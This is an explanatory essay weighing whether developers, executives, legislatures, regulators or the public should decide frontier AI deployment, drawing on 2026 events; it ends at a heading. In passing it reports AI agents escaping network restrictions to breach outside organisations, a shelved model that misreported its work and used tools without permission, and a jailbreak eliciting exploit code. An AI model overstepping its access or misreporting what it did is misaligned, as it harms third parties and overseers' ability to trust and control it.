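# Who should decide whether a frontier AI model is deployed: legislatures, executives, regulators or the public

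## What a deployment decision is and what final authority over it means

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. A few companies build them, mainly in the United States and China. Deployment means making such a model available for use, whether to the company's own staff, to selected partners, to the public, or as files that anyone can download. Until recently, the company that built a model decided on its own when to deploy it. That changed as models became able to find flaws in widely used software and to help with research on viruses. In June 2026, an order from the United States government caused a leading company to shut off two models it had released three days earlier. Developers, presidents, parliaments, regulators and voters all have some claim to final authority over such decisions.

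### Frontier models and the people who do not use them

The definition above follows the wording that companies agreed to at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several alternatives, based on relative capability, risk or the amount of training computation, along with the view that the term is hype. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) limits the term to models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art.

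Governments have tended to set a numerical threshold for training computation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, and a US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, set the threshold for reporting at 10<sup>26</sup>, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts. Such thresholds are easy to check but also fairly easy to get around. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four techniques that give a developer frontier capability below the training threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and using more computation when the model answers. Specialised models can also fall below the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) concerns a protein-design model trained with a tenth of the computation in the EU's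 threshold, which the European Commission could still designate by a separate decision. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides which releases are reviewed.

The danger to outsiders comes mostly from what other people can do with a model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, across critical infrastructure. Such a list can help defenders repair systems or help attackers break into them. A patient whose records are on a vulnerable hospital server is exposed even if they have never used the model. Biology raises the same problem. In Anthropic's tests, its next generation of models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The company acknowledged that this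 skill could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

Economists would call this an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that when a release makes hacking easier, victims and institutions bear most of the cost, and the developer does not fully account for that cost when deciding who gets access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, likewise says that developers bear only some of the potential cost of the risks. This is a reason for somebody besides the developer and its customers to have a say, but it does not establish who that should be.

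### The stages of deployment

A model can pass through four stages: internal use, selected partners, general release and open weights. Many models stop before the last.

Internal use is the first stage of deployment and gets the least attention. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months. Models at this stage often have access to the company's code and training systems, and staff sometimes use versions without the safety filters applied to the public release.

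Definitions of deployment differ on whether it includes a developer's internal use of a model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines it as the release of a model, application or service, which excludes internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that "deploy" could in most cases be read more broadly than public or commercial release. The broader meaning is more useful because a model can harm outsiders before any customer has it. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of another company, Hugging Face (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, *Who Can Say No?*, 2026). A developer can withdraw internal access at any time, but it must first notice the problem. OpenAI's engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but understood its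 wider significance only after an audit in July.

The next stage is release to selected partners. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for the general public. To give defenders a head start, it offered the model through *Project Glasswing* to companies such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The partners used the model over the internet, on servers that Anthropic or its cloud providers ran, so Anthropic could end their access without having to recover anything from them.

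Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic released a public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June 2026, less than three months after deeming existing safeguards insufficient. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen users' requests and divert those about cybersecurity, and most of those about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model. On the same day Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, so one model was in general and restricted release at once. A deployment decision therefore covers a model, its safeguards and its users, and an authority that could only approve or reject "the model" would miss much of what Anthropic was deciding. Whoever decides must also judge how well the safeguards hold. Anthropic's public bounty produced no universal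 jailbreak (a general method of getting past the safeguards) in over 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial.

A general release is reversible as long as the developer keeps the model on servers it controls. For example, on 12 June the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the company disabled both models for everybody that night. It restored them about two weeks later. But switching off a model does not recall the answers it has already given, or a rival model that someone has trained on those answers. Anthropic says others have attempted this kind of training, known as distillation, on a large scale with Claude.

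The last stage is the release of open weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), staff of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, call such releases "one-directional". A developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The developer also can't see who is using an open model, and users can remove its safeguards by training it further. The developer may publish a repaired version, but nobody has to install it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the risks cross borders, so one country's permission is in effect permission for all.

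Open weights also let outside researchers inspect a model and let hospitals or governments keep sensitive data on their own premises. Tse and colleagues expect misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because the largest models take so much computing power and skill to run and modify. That limits the danger but does not make the release reversible. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that when nobody can reverse a decision, control exists only if someone can prevent or constrain it beforehand.

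### Four powers

Final authority over a deployment is the power to permit or stop it with a decision that no other body can ordinarily overrule. It consists of four separate powers, which different bodies can hold.

Somebody has to set a general standard for how much risk is acceptable and what evidence a developer must produce, and somebody has to apply that standard to a particular model. Somebody may also have the power to stop a model in an emergency, usually quickly and on incomplete evidence. Finally, somebody may have the power to overturn the others' decisions, whether those decisions allow or block deployment.

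The release of Fable 5 shows that different bodies can hold these powers. Anthropic set the standard in April, when it said that a general release would have to wait for safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse reliably. In June it found that its own model met that standard. The Commerce Department then used an emergency stop. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the department lifted the restrictions after two weeks of work with the company. No court, legislature or regulator ruled on the release or the stop, so no one used the fourth power.

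The powers require different abilities. A legislature can debate a standard in public for a year, since the standard covers models that do not exist yet. Applying the standard requires access to a particular model and people who can test it, probably within weeks. An emergency stop requires somebody who can act overnight. Overturning a decision requires independence from whoever made it, and slowness does less harm here, at least if the model stays off in the meantime. A person could favour the legislature for setting standards and somebody else for emergency stops.

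The list does not include the power to advise. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that independent evaluators can examine a model and warn about it but cannot stop its deployment. The same is true of outside testing before a release, known as pre-release review, unless a law or contract attaches consequences to the result.

A legislature can reverse another body's decision "in the ordinary course" only if it has a regular procedure for doing so, such as an override vote that cancels a particular decision. The general power to pass a new statute doesn't count, because legislatures nearly always have it, and no other body in a democracy would then ever have final authority. In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) uses "final authority" for a different decision: whether a company that has adopted an AI system should let it take some action, such as changing a live database. Wang would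 give that decision to the company that bears the consequences, while accepting strong authority further up over the release of dangerous capabilities. Here, the term covers only the decision to release a model.

### The default rule

The default rule determines what happens to a model if the body in charge does nothing, and it can matter more than which body is in charge.

Under licensing, a developer may not release a model without official permission. Under the opposite rule, the developer may release it unless somebody objects. Suppose an agency can examine four models a year and developers finish ten. The six it cannot examine would wait under licensing but be released under the opposite rule, even with the same agency staff, expertise and opinions about AI.

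The default also determines who has to do the work. A developer that needs approval will bring its evidence to the agency, and will bring more if asked. An agency that can only block a release has to learn about the model, obtain access and build a case in limited time. An official who must approve a release will have to answer for any disaster, which probably encourages caution, whereas one who merely failed to object is harder to hold responsible. The effect is extreme for a legislature because most bills never pass. Requiring a statute for each release would come close to a ban, while allowing release unless a statute forbade it would come close to no control.

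There are intermediate rules, such as a waiting period during which an authority can object. A body that can only block a release needs a rule like this for open-weight models, because an objection is useless once people have downloaded the weights.

Under US law, developers can generally release a model without government approval. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the review that President Trump ordered in June 2026 as voluntary, with up to 30 days for the government to examine a model and no licensing or preclearance. Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memorandum that predates these events, concluded that a full licensing regime would almost certainly need new legislation. In practice, however, developers may already need the government's approval. In July, Constantin (2026)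 reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By October, Conner (2026) was treating the arrangement as de facto licensing in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*. A developer that has seen the government switch off a competitor's model has good reason to wait for approval, even though no statute requires it.

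### The competing decision-makers

The developer decides wherever nobody else does. Its main rivals are the legislature, the executive, an independent regulator and the public.

A legislature is the elected assembly that makes statutes, such as the US Congress. It could rule on a single model by name, but it would more likely delegate the decision to another body, within limits set by statute. The executive is the president or prime minister, together with the ministers and departments under their direction. In the US, it includes the Commerce Department. An independent regulator is an expert public body whose heads the government of the day cannot freely direct or dismiss. A technical office inside a ministry is part of the executive, even if its staff are experts.

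In a direct public decision, residents themselves decide whether a model is deployed, either in a referendum, where everyone may vote, or through a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. An assembly has final authority only if a law requires the government to follow its recommendations.

The contrast between legislature and executive is sharpest in the United States, where voters elect the president and Congress separately and the two often disagree. In a parliamentary system such as the United Kingdom's, the government needs the confidence of the elected chamber to stay in office, and its ministers usually lead the majority there. The same party leadership would therefore normally be behind both a statute about a model and a minister's order about it. Some difference remains, because a bill has to survive public debate and amendment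 and an order may not, but an argument for Congress over the president would need to be adapted for the United Kingdom.

### Who holds the four powers now

In the United States, as of late 2026, developers mostly set the standard and apply it to their own models. California and New York require them to publish a safety plan and comply with it, though Delaney and colleagues note that neither state sets a minimum for what the plan must achieve. The federal executive finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The executive has also used export controls as an emergency stop, and the courts or a new act of Congress could overturn its decisions. In the European Union, the legislature set the outline of the standard in the AI Act. Developers that sign the accompanying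 code of practice judge for themselves whether a model's risk is acceptable and report to the Commission's AI Office, as *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains. The Commission can order a model off the market, and the EU's courts can annul the order. *Beyond Training* calls the United Kingdom's frontier regulation "emerging" and less prescriptive than the EU's. Developers there set and apply the standard, and the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement. An emergency stop or a reversal would have to rest on ministers' general powers, the courts or a new act of Parliament. In China, the executive holds most of all four powers. The Cyberspace Administration writes the rules for public AI services, requires many of them to file before launch and can have them suspended. A developer that disagrees must in practice appeal to other organs of the same party-led state.

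## The case for leaving the decision with the developer

If no public body has final authority over a release, the developer has it. The law then applies mostly after release, when victims can sue and prosecutors can charge people who misuse the model. Most software has always reached the public this way, and four claims support treating frontier models the same: developers know their models best; lawsuits and lost customers already give them reason to be careful; approval systems delay benefits and protect established companies; and a government that can withhold software can use that power against speech.

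### Who holds this view

House Speaker Mike Johnson made a political case for leaving the decision with developers on two television programmes on 13 September 2026, just after the heads of several laboratories had called for a slower pace. According to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, Johnson opposed a moratorium, warned about China and said the companies had a corporate responsibility to make AI safe. The night before Johnson's appearances, David Sacks, who built the Trump administration's hands-off approach to AI, had responded to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, by telling the laboratories to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

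Sacks was right that a company needs no permission to slow down, but that doesn't settle whether it should need permission to release a model. Johnson's remarks bear more directly on release, although they leave open what should happen when a company fails in its responsibility. Not all Republicans shared his view. Spencer Cox, the governor of Utah, said the same day that the federal government needed a much bigger role.

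In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues that any agency with the power to decide when a model is safe enough will probably succumb to regulatory capture and political pressure, and could punish companies that the administration dislikes. Londoño cites the shutdown of Anthropic's models in June as an example. Officials acted on verbal evidence, there was no public standard for what would count as safe, and Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get the restrictions lifted.

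In the same Cato Institute article, Londoño still asks Congress for a statutory regime, confined to significant risks and with clear limits on the regulators. Londoño also grants that an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, would offer more due process than the White House did. The objection is therefore mainly to official discretion, and a narrow statute could meet much of it. A Washington Examiner opinion piece comes closer to leaving the decision entirely with developers. It argues that guardrails don't require licensing, because most frontier developers have already agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, evaluate their models before launch.

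### What developers know

A developer watches its model throughout training and can test it for months before any outsider has access. No public body can match that today. But even the developer may not know its model well, as the Hugging Face incident showed at OpenAI. Anthropic checked its own evaluations for such incidents only after a competitor's disclosure. It scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, found three incidents, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

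In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says developers should have to document their safety evidence before continuing a frontier training run. Ideally they would produce a "safety case", the kind of structured argument a nuclear operator makes to show that a plant is safe. OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make such a case as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

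Knowing more about a model also doesn't settle how much risk to accept on other people's behalf. A surgeon knows more about an operation than the patient does, but still needs the patient's consent. The developer's knowledge is a good reason to have it do much of the testing and hand over the results, but a weaker reason to let it make the final decision.

### Liability and reputation

Liability is the most promising way to address harm to outsiders. If a company must pay for the damage its model does, it has a financial reason to consider that damage before releasing the model, and no official has to approve the release. A Cato Institute analysis of a draft federal AI bill leans this way. It recommends relying as far as possible on the common law, the judge-made rules that include most negligence law.

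However, a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and a release has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer's expected loss is at most $1 billion, since bankruptcy wipes out the rest of the claim. If waiting would cost it $3 billion in sales, releasing the model is more profitable than waiting, even if the courts never make a mistake.

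Whether liability can discipline a developer depends on the size of the harm and the developer's assets. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's framework defines a systemic risk as a foreseeable event that could kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The largest developers could pay $1 billion. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months. Liability could therefore discipline a large company over a serious accident. It would work less well for a catastrophe many times larger, or for a small developer that publishes open weights and has few assets to seize. A legislature could require developers to carry insurance, which would increase the money available for damages, but then a public body would be setting a condition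 for release.

Liability can also be hard to prove. When a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital, the victim may never learn which model was used. A court would also have to decide whether the developer should answer for the criminal's act. The threat of lawsuits may also be weaker than the argument assumes. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) cites the view of Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, that the commission could do much more to hold the industry liable.

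Developers face reputational pressure sooner than they face the courts. The Cato Institute (2024) argued that users who dislike a company's model are free to choose another, and pointed to the "disastrous" release of Google's Gemini. Developers seem to care about public confidence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed a slower pace of AI development in September 2026 and said the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in US companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

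But customers punish a company mainly for what it does to them. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), lists other intrusions that OpenAI admitted after the Hugging Face breach, including one into an Australian government health portal. The people who depended on that portal had no OpenAI subscription to cancel. Concern for its reputation also restrains a company only if the public finds out what it did. LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold said after these incidents that voluntary reports from AI companies had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory ones.

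### Delay and established companies

Approval takes time, and people go without the benefits of a useful model until it is approved. A hospital that could have used the model to find flaws in its own software stays exposed for longer. Such losses are hard to count, which makes them easier for an already cautious official to overlook.

Requiring approval may also hurt small companies more than large ones. A company with one product may not survive a six-month wait, while a company with twenty can sell the others. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who favour more oversight, concede that it has fixed costs which the largest laboratories absorb most easily. Karpf, who opposes self-regulation, complains that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, giving Anthropic an advantage over its rivals.

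At the frontier, though, the entry barrier is mostly the cost of computing. A review that applied only to the most capable models would add little to what their developers already spend, and it would not affect small companies. It would delay releases, but some of that delay would happen anyway. Anthropic, for example, chose to keep its Mythos-class models from the general public for two months. The wait an agency would impose should be compared with that one, and the record of approval agencies in other fields is relevant to that comparison.

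### Free expression

The free-expression objection would apply even to an honest and competent regulator. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects what AI models produce, because Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source and because developers make expressive choices when they select training data and design guardrails. Barthold compares these choices with the editorial control that the Supreme Court recognised in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case about social media platforms.

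If that is correct, an order to withhold a model looks like a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before anyone has heard it. American courts presume such bans unconstitutional. The Cato Institute's analysis of the draft bill, written days after the June shutdown, says that "AI tools are speech" and objects that one official's decision can suppress an entire model. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026) adds that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits.

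An administration that disliked a model's answers about an election could cite a security flaw and order the model off the market. But the courts have not settled how far the First Amendment covers AI models, and these models do more than produce text. An agent that breaks into a hospital's network is not expressing an opinion, and a rule restricting that ability is much easier to defend than a rule about which opinions a model may express. The Cato analysis would allow for this distinction, since its standards would be neutral about content and suppress nothing beyond "limited, enumerated catastrophic harms". Most of the current disputes over releases concern cyberattacks and biological weapons, which would presumably be on that list.

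The part of the objection that survives concerns the remedy. Ordering a whole model off the market because of its hacking skills also stops millions of lawful conversations, so a government that takes speech seriously should prefer a narrower measure, such as requiring filters on dangerous requests. The objection doesn't give the developer the final decision either, because a judge resolves any dispute between the developer and the government over whether an order violates the First Amendment.

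### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The best recent evidence for leaving the decision with the developer comes from September 2026, when OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company made the decision after its own researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become worse in two respects: it was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pressed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

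The decision shows that a developer can find a problem weeks before launch and hold the product back, at some commercial cost. An outside agency might have noticed the problem later, or might not have tested for deception at all.

Still, one case is weak evidence. Zeff calls it rare for a major developer to drop a release over safety. OpenAI chose the tests and set the standard, and Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, notes that the company confirmed the decision only after the Journal's report. Paying customers would also have noticed the defects. A business does not want an agent that misreports its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to withhold the model. A harder test would be a model that served its customers perfectly but also made it easier to attack other people's computers. OpenAI faced a closer case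 with the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which it found to pose potentially critical cybersecurity risks. It released that model in September after, by its own account, significantly strengthening the protections against harmful cyber actions.

### Waiting while competitors release

A developer that delays a release may lose its customers to one that doesn't. Suppose two companies each have a risky model. Releasing lets a company take the market if its competitor waits, and keeps it from falling behind if its competitor releases. Both companies therefore release, even if both would have preferred that neither did so yet.

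Rosenbacke and colleagues take the laboratory heads' public statements of September 2026 to mean that the pace is too fast and that no laboratory can slow down alone. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI's conduct that summer suggests that the claim is too strong for short delays. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs until 28 August. Anthropic did not follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had insisted only days before that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. OpenAI says the pause hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build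 more capable AI* (2026). Yet *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that by 11 September so many people were using GPT-6 Astra that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company can evidently survive a pause of a few weeks. Nobody has tried a pause of a year, and saying that slowing down alone is impossible also gives a chief executive an excuse not to try.

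Developers could in principle solve the problem by agreeing among themselves. Siddiqui reports that at a staff meeting Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause with other laboratories, though agreement might be hard to reach. Competitors who agree to delay their products may also break antitrust law, and Saunders notes that the laboratories had asked Congress for a bill on the subject. Even a voluntary agreement may therefore need legislation.

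### Three questions for a developer

Whether a company can resist such pressure depends partly on who inside it has the authority to refuse. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke et al., October 2026) proposes three questions that every developer should answer in public.

If the decision stays with the developer, the company would have to say who inside it can stop a training run or a deployment, and who answers for letting it go ahead. Someone who can only recommend a delay does not count. The company would also have to say whether its decision to stop would hold if competitors carried on, who outside the company checks the decision, and what they can do if they disagree. Finally, it would have to say what happens when AI helps to build new AI faster than anyone can check it.

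The paper sets a standard for the answers because a company could reply with general statements of support. An answer must name a person, give the date the arrangement took effect and include a number that others can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It must also describe a stop that the company has used, or has tested under independent observation, or admit that there has been none.

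OpenAI could answer part of the first question well. It has stopped a release, and it says an alignment evaluation can now block a model even from internal use. But it is unclear from Jain's public explanation who made the Astra decision, or whether Altman could have overruled it. If the head of safety can stop a launch against the chief executive's wishes, the company has an internal check. But if the chief executive merely agreed this time, the decision could be different when more money is at stake.

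Outside evaluators would probably be a weak check on a developer's decisions. Anthropic has promised to give them the same access as employees, but Rosenbacke and colleagues found no laboratory that had described anyone outside the company with the power to stop anything. Karpf doubts that such evaluators would stay independent, because they would either earn industry salaries paid by people with a stake in the company, or earn much less and eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf argues that bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires the banks to accept them.

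On the third question, the paper proposes that each developer publish how long a model took to build, how long an independent team took to check it, and a rule for what the team must finish before the next step begins. A growing gap between the two times would be a sign that checking had fallen behind, although a long review can still be done badly.

The proposal has its own weaknesses. The paper supports it mainly with fifty analogies, from football referees to bank supervision, and acknowledges that the theories it draws on do not establish that the measures will work. Three of its four authors also work on tools for this kind of decision review. But answering the questions takes little effort, and a developer that wants to keep the final decision has an obvious reason to do it. The paper says publication is unlikely to be enough and proposes that contracts later give an outside supervisor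 the power to stop a release. A developer could still withdraw from such a contract or move the work to another country, so the paper concludes that lasting oversight of the most powerful systems will need a statute.

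## The case for the executive

A statute can take years to pass, but a developer may plan to release a dangerous model next week. In the meantime, the executive is usually the only public body able to act. Alexander Hamilton argued in *Federalist* No. 70 (1788) that one person generally acts with more "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch" than a group, and that it is harder to tell whom to blame when a group makes a mistake.

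A minister can sign an order in an afternoon, without waiting for a hearing or a vote. That speed matters once a model is available, because each day of delay gives attackers more time to use it and competitors more time to collect its answers to train their own models.

Some of the evidence about a release may also be secret. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign military is trying to access a model, or that the model can find a flaw in a system the government has not yet repaired. The executive employs people with clearance to see such evidence and can order agencies to act on it. A court could also delay a release, but only the executive could repair the government's systems in the meantime. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported an official's view that two Anthropic models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened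 its national security systems, perhaps within weeks.

Finally, voters can hold a president responsible more easily than 535 members of Congress, who can blame each other. If a model the president allowed helps someone shut down a power grid, voters know whom to blame. This is probably the weakest of the arguments, because a presidential election covers every issue at once, a US president in a second term cannot run again, and voters can only judge decisions they know about.

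### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after disputes within the administration over how strict it should be had delayed it for weeks. Much of the order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns defending government computers and critical infrastructure. Section 3, which deals with new models, gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers.

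Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark. If a model is covered, its developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will receive it early.

The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, so the public may wait much longer. The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so it would presumably not cover a model that could help someone design a biological virus but was poor at hacking. The Congressional Research Service points out that a voluntary review leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part or the review is too short to find the risks.

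The order also states that nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models, a clause both sides later cited. A White House official described the order as barring such requirements, but the clause only stops officials from basing them on Section 3. Developers could not enforce the clause in court, because the order creates no legal rights against the government. Section 5 expressly preserves the powers that departments hold under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those laws.

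### What the June order barred

On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter privately notifies a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export, effective immediately. According to Just Security, Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. No administration had previously used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

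Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick's order required a licence to send the models out of the United States or release them to a foreign national anywhere. US citizens and lawful residents do not count as foreign nationals under these rules, so an American at home could lawfully have kept using Fable 5. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* likewise points out that the directive did not order a general public shutdown. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to suspend access for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. That is closer to the text, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, than the account in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which describes the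 controls as removing the public's access.

Anthropic complied by shutting the models down for everyone, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time and faced penalties if it let a foreigner in. Lutnick had not formally banned foreign use, since Anthropic could apply for licences, but the company had none that Friday evening. An order about foreigners therefore took the models away from Americans too, and the government never had to claim a power over domestic releases.

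### The dispute over the jailbreak

The two sides disagreed about what had happened before the letter. In the government's account, given by David Sacks and summarised by Rozenshtein, a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5, and Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Lutnick's letter gave a further reason, officials' fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models.

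Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them. The company argued that new releases would practically stop if the government applied the same standard to everyone. teiss also quotes a person close to Anthropic as saying that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

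Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon's researchers had prompted the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. If that is right, the order was protecting the United States from a capability that China already had.

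This evidence comes from an interested party. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks and that it "wasn't based on a phone call", as S&P Global (2026) reported. Kessler said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does such evaluations. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, because strong safeguards can still have a serious hole, but outsiders could not tell from them whether the order was justified.

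Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "transparent, fair, clear" statutory process, but that this order did not meet that standard. The company complied and negotiated.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5, and the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which credits Anthropic with committing to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

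In return, the government got a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised earlier access to future models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing. An executive can evidently obtain changes from a developer within weeks. It is less clear that these changes justified taking the model away from hundreds of millions of people. If the government did test Fable 5 before launch, it could have raised its objections then, with much less disruption.

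The episode also weakens the claim that an executive gives voters one identifiable person to hold responsible. Lutnick signed the letter, but six days later two Democratic and two Republican members of the House still had to ask who in the administration would decide whether to restore access. In their own letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they also asked what evidence and criteria the department had used.

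### GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. A source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

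OpenAI agreed, and began a limited preview on 26 June. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company sent the government the names of customers and the government gave feedback. OpenAI's tests had put the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, below the company's threshold for critical cyber risk. When tested on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one. The administration was therefore more cautious than the developer's standard required. OpenAI called the preview a short-term step and said it should not become the "long-term default".

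CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Late on 7 July the company announced a public launch for 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had given a "green light". A White House official denied this, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

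OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government's leadership, according to *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026). Sam Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were. He had no objection to government testing as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

This is a stronger argument for executive review than the Anthropic order. Officials raised their concerns before launch, nobody lost a product they were already using, and general release was delayed by only about two weeks. But the public cannot judge whether the delay made anyone safer without knowing what OpenAI changed.

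### Gold Eagle and the unpublished framework

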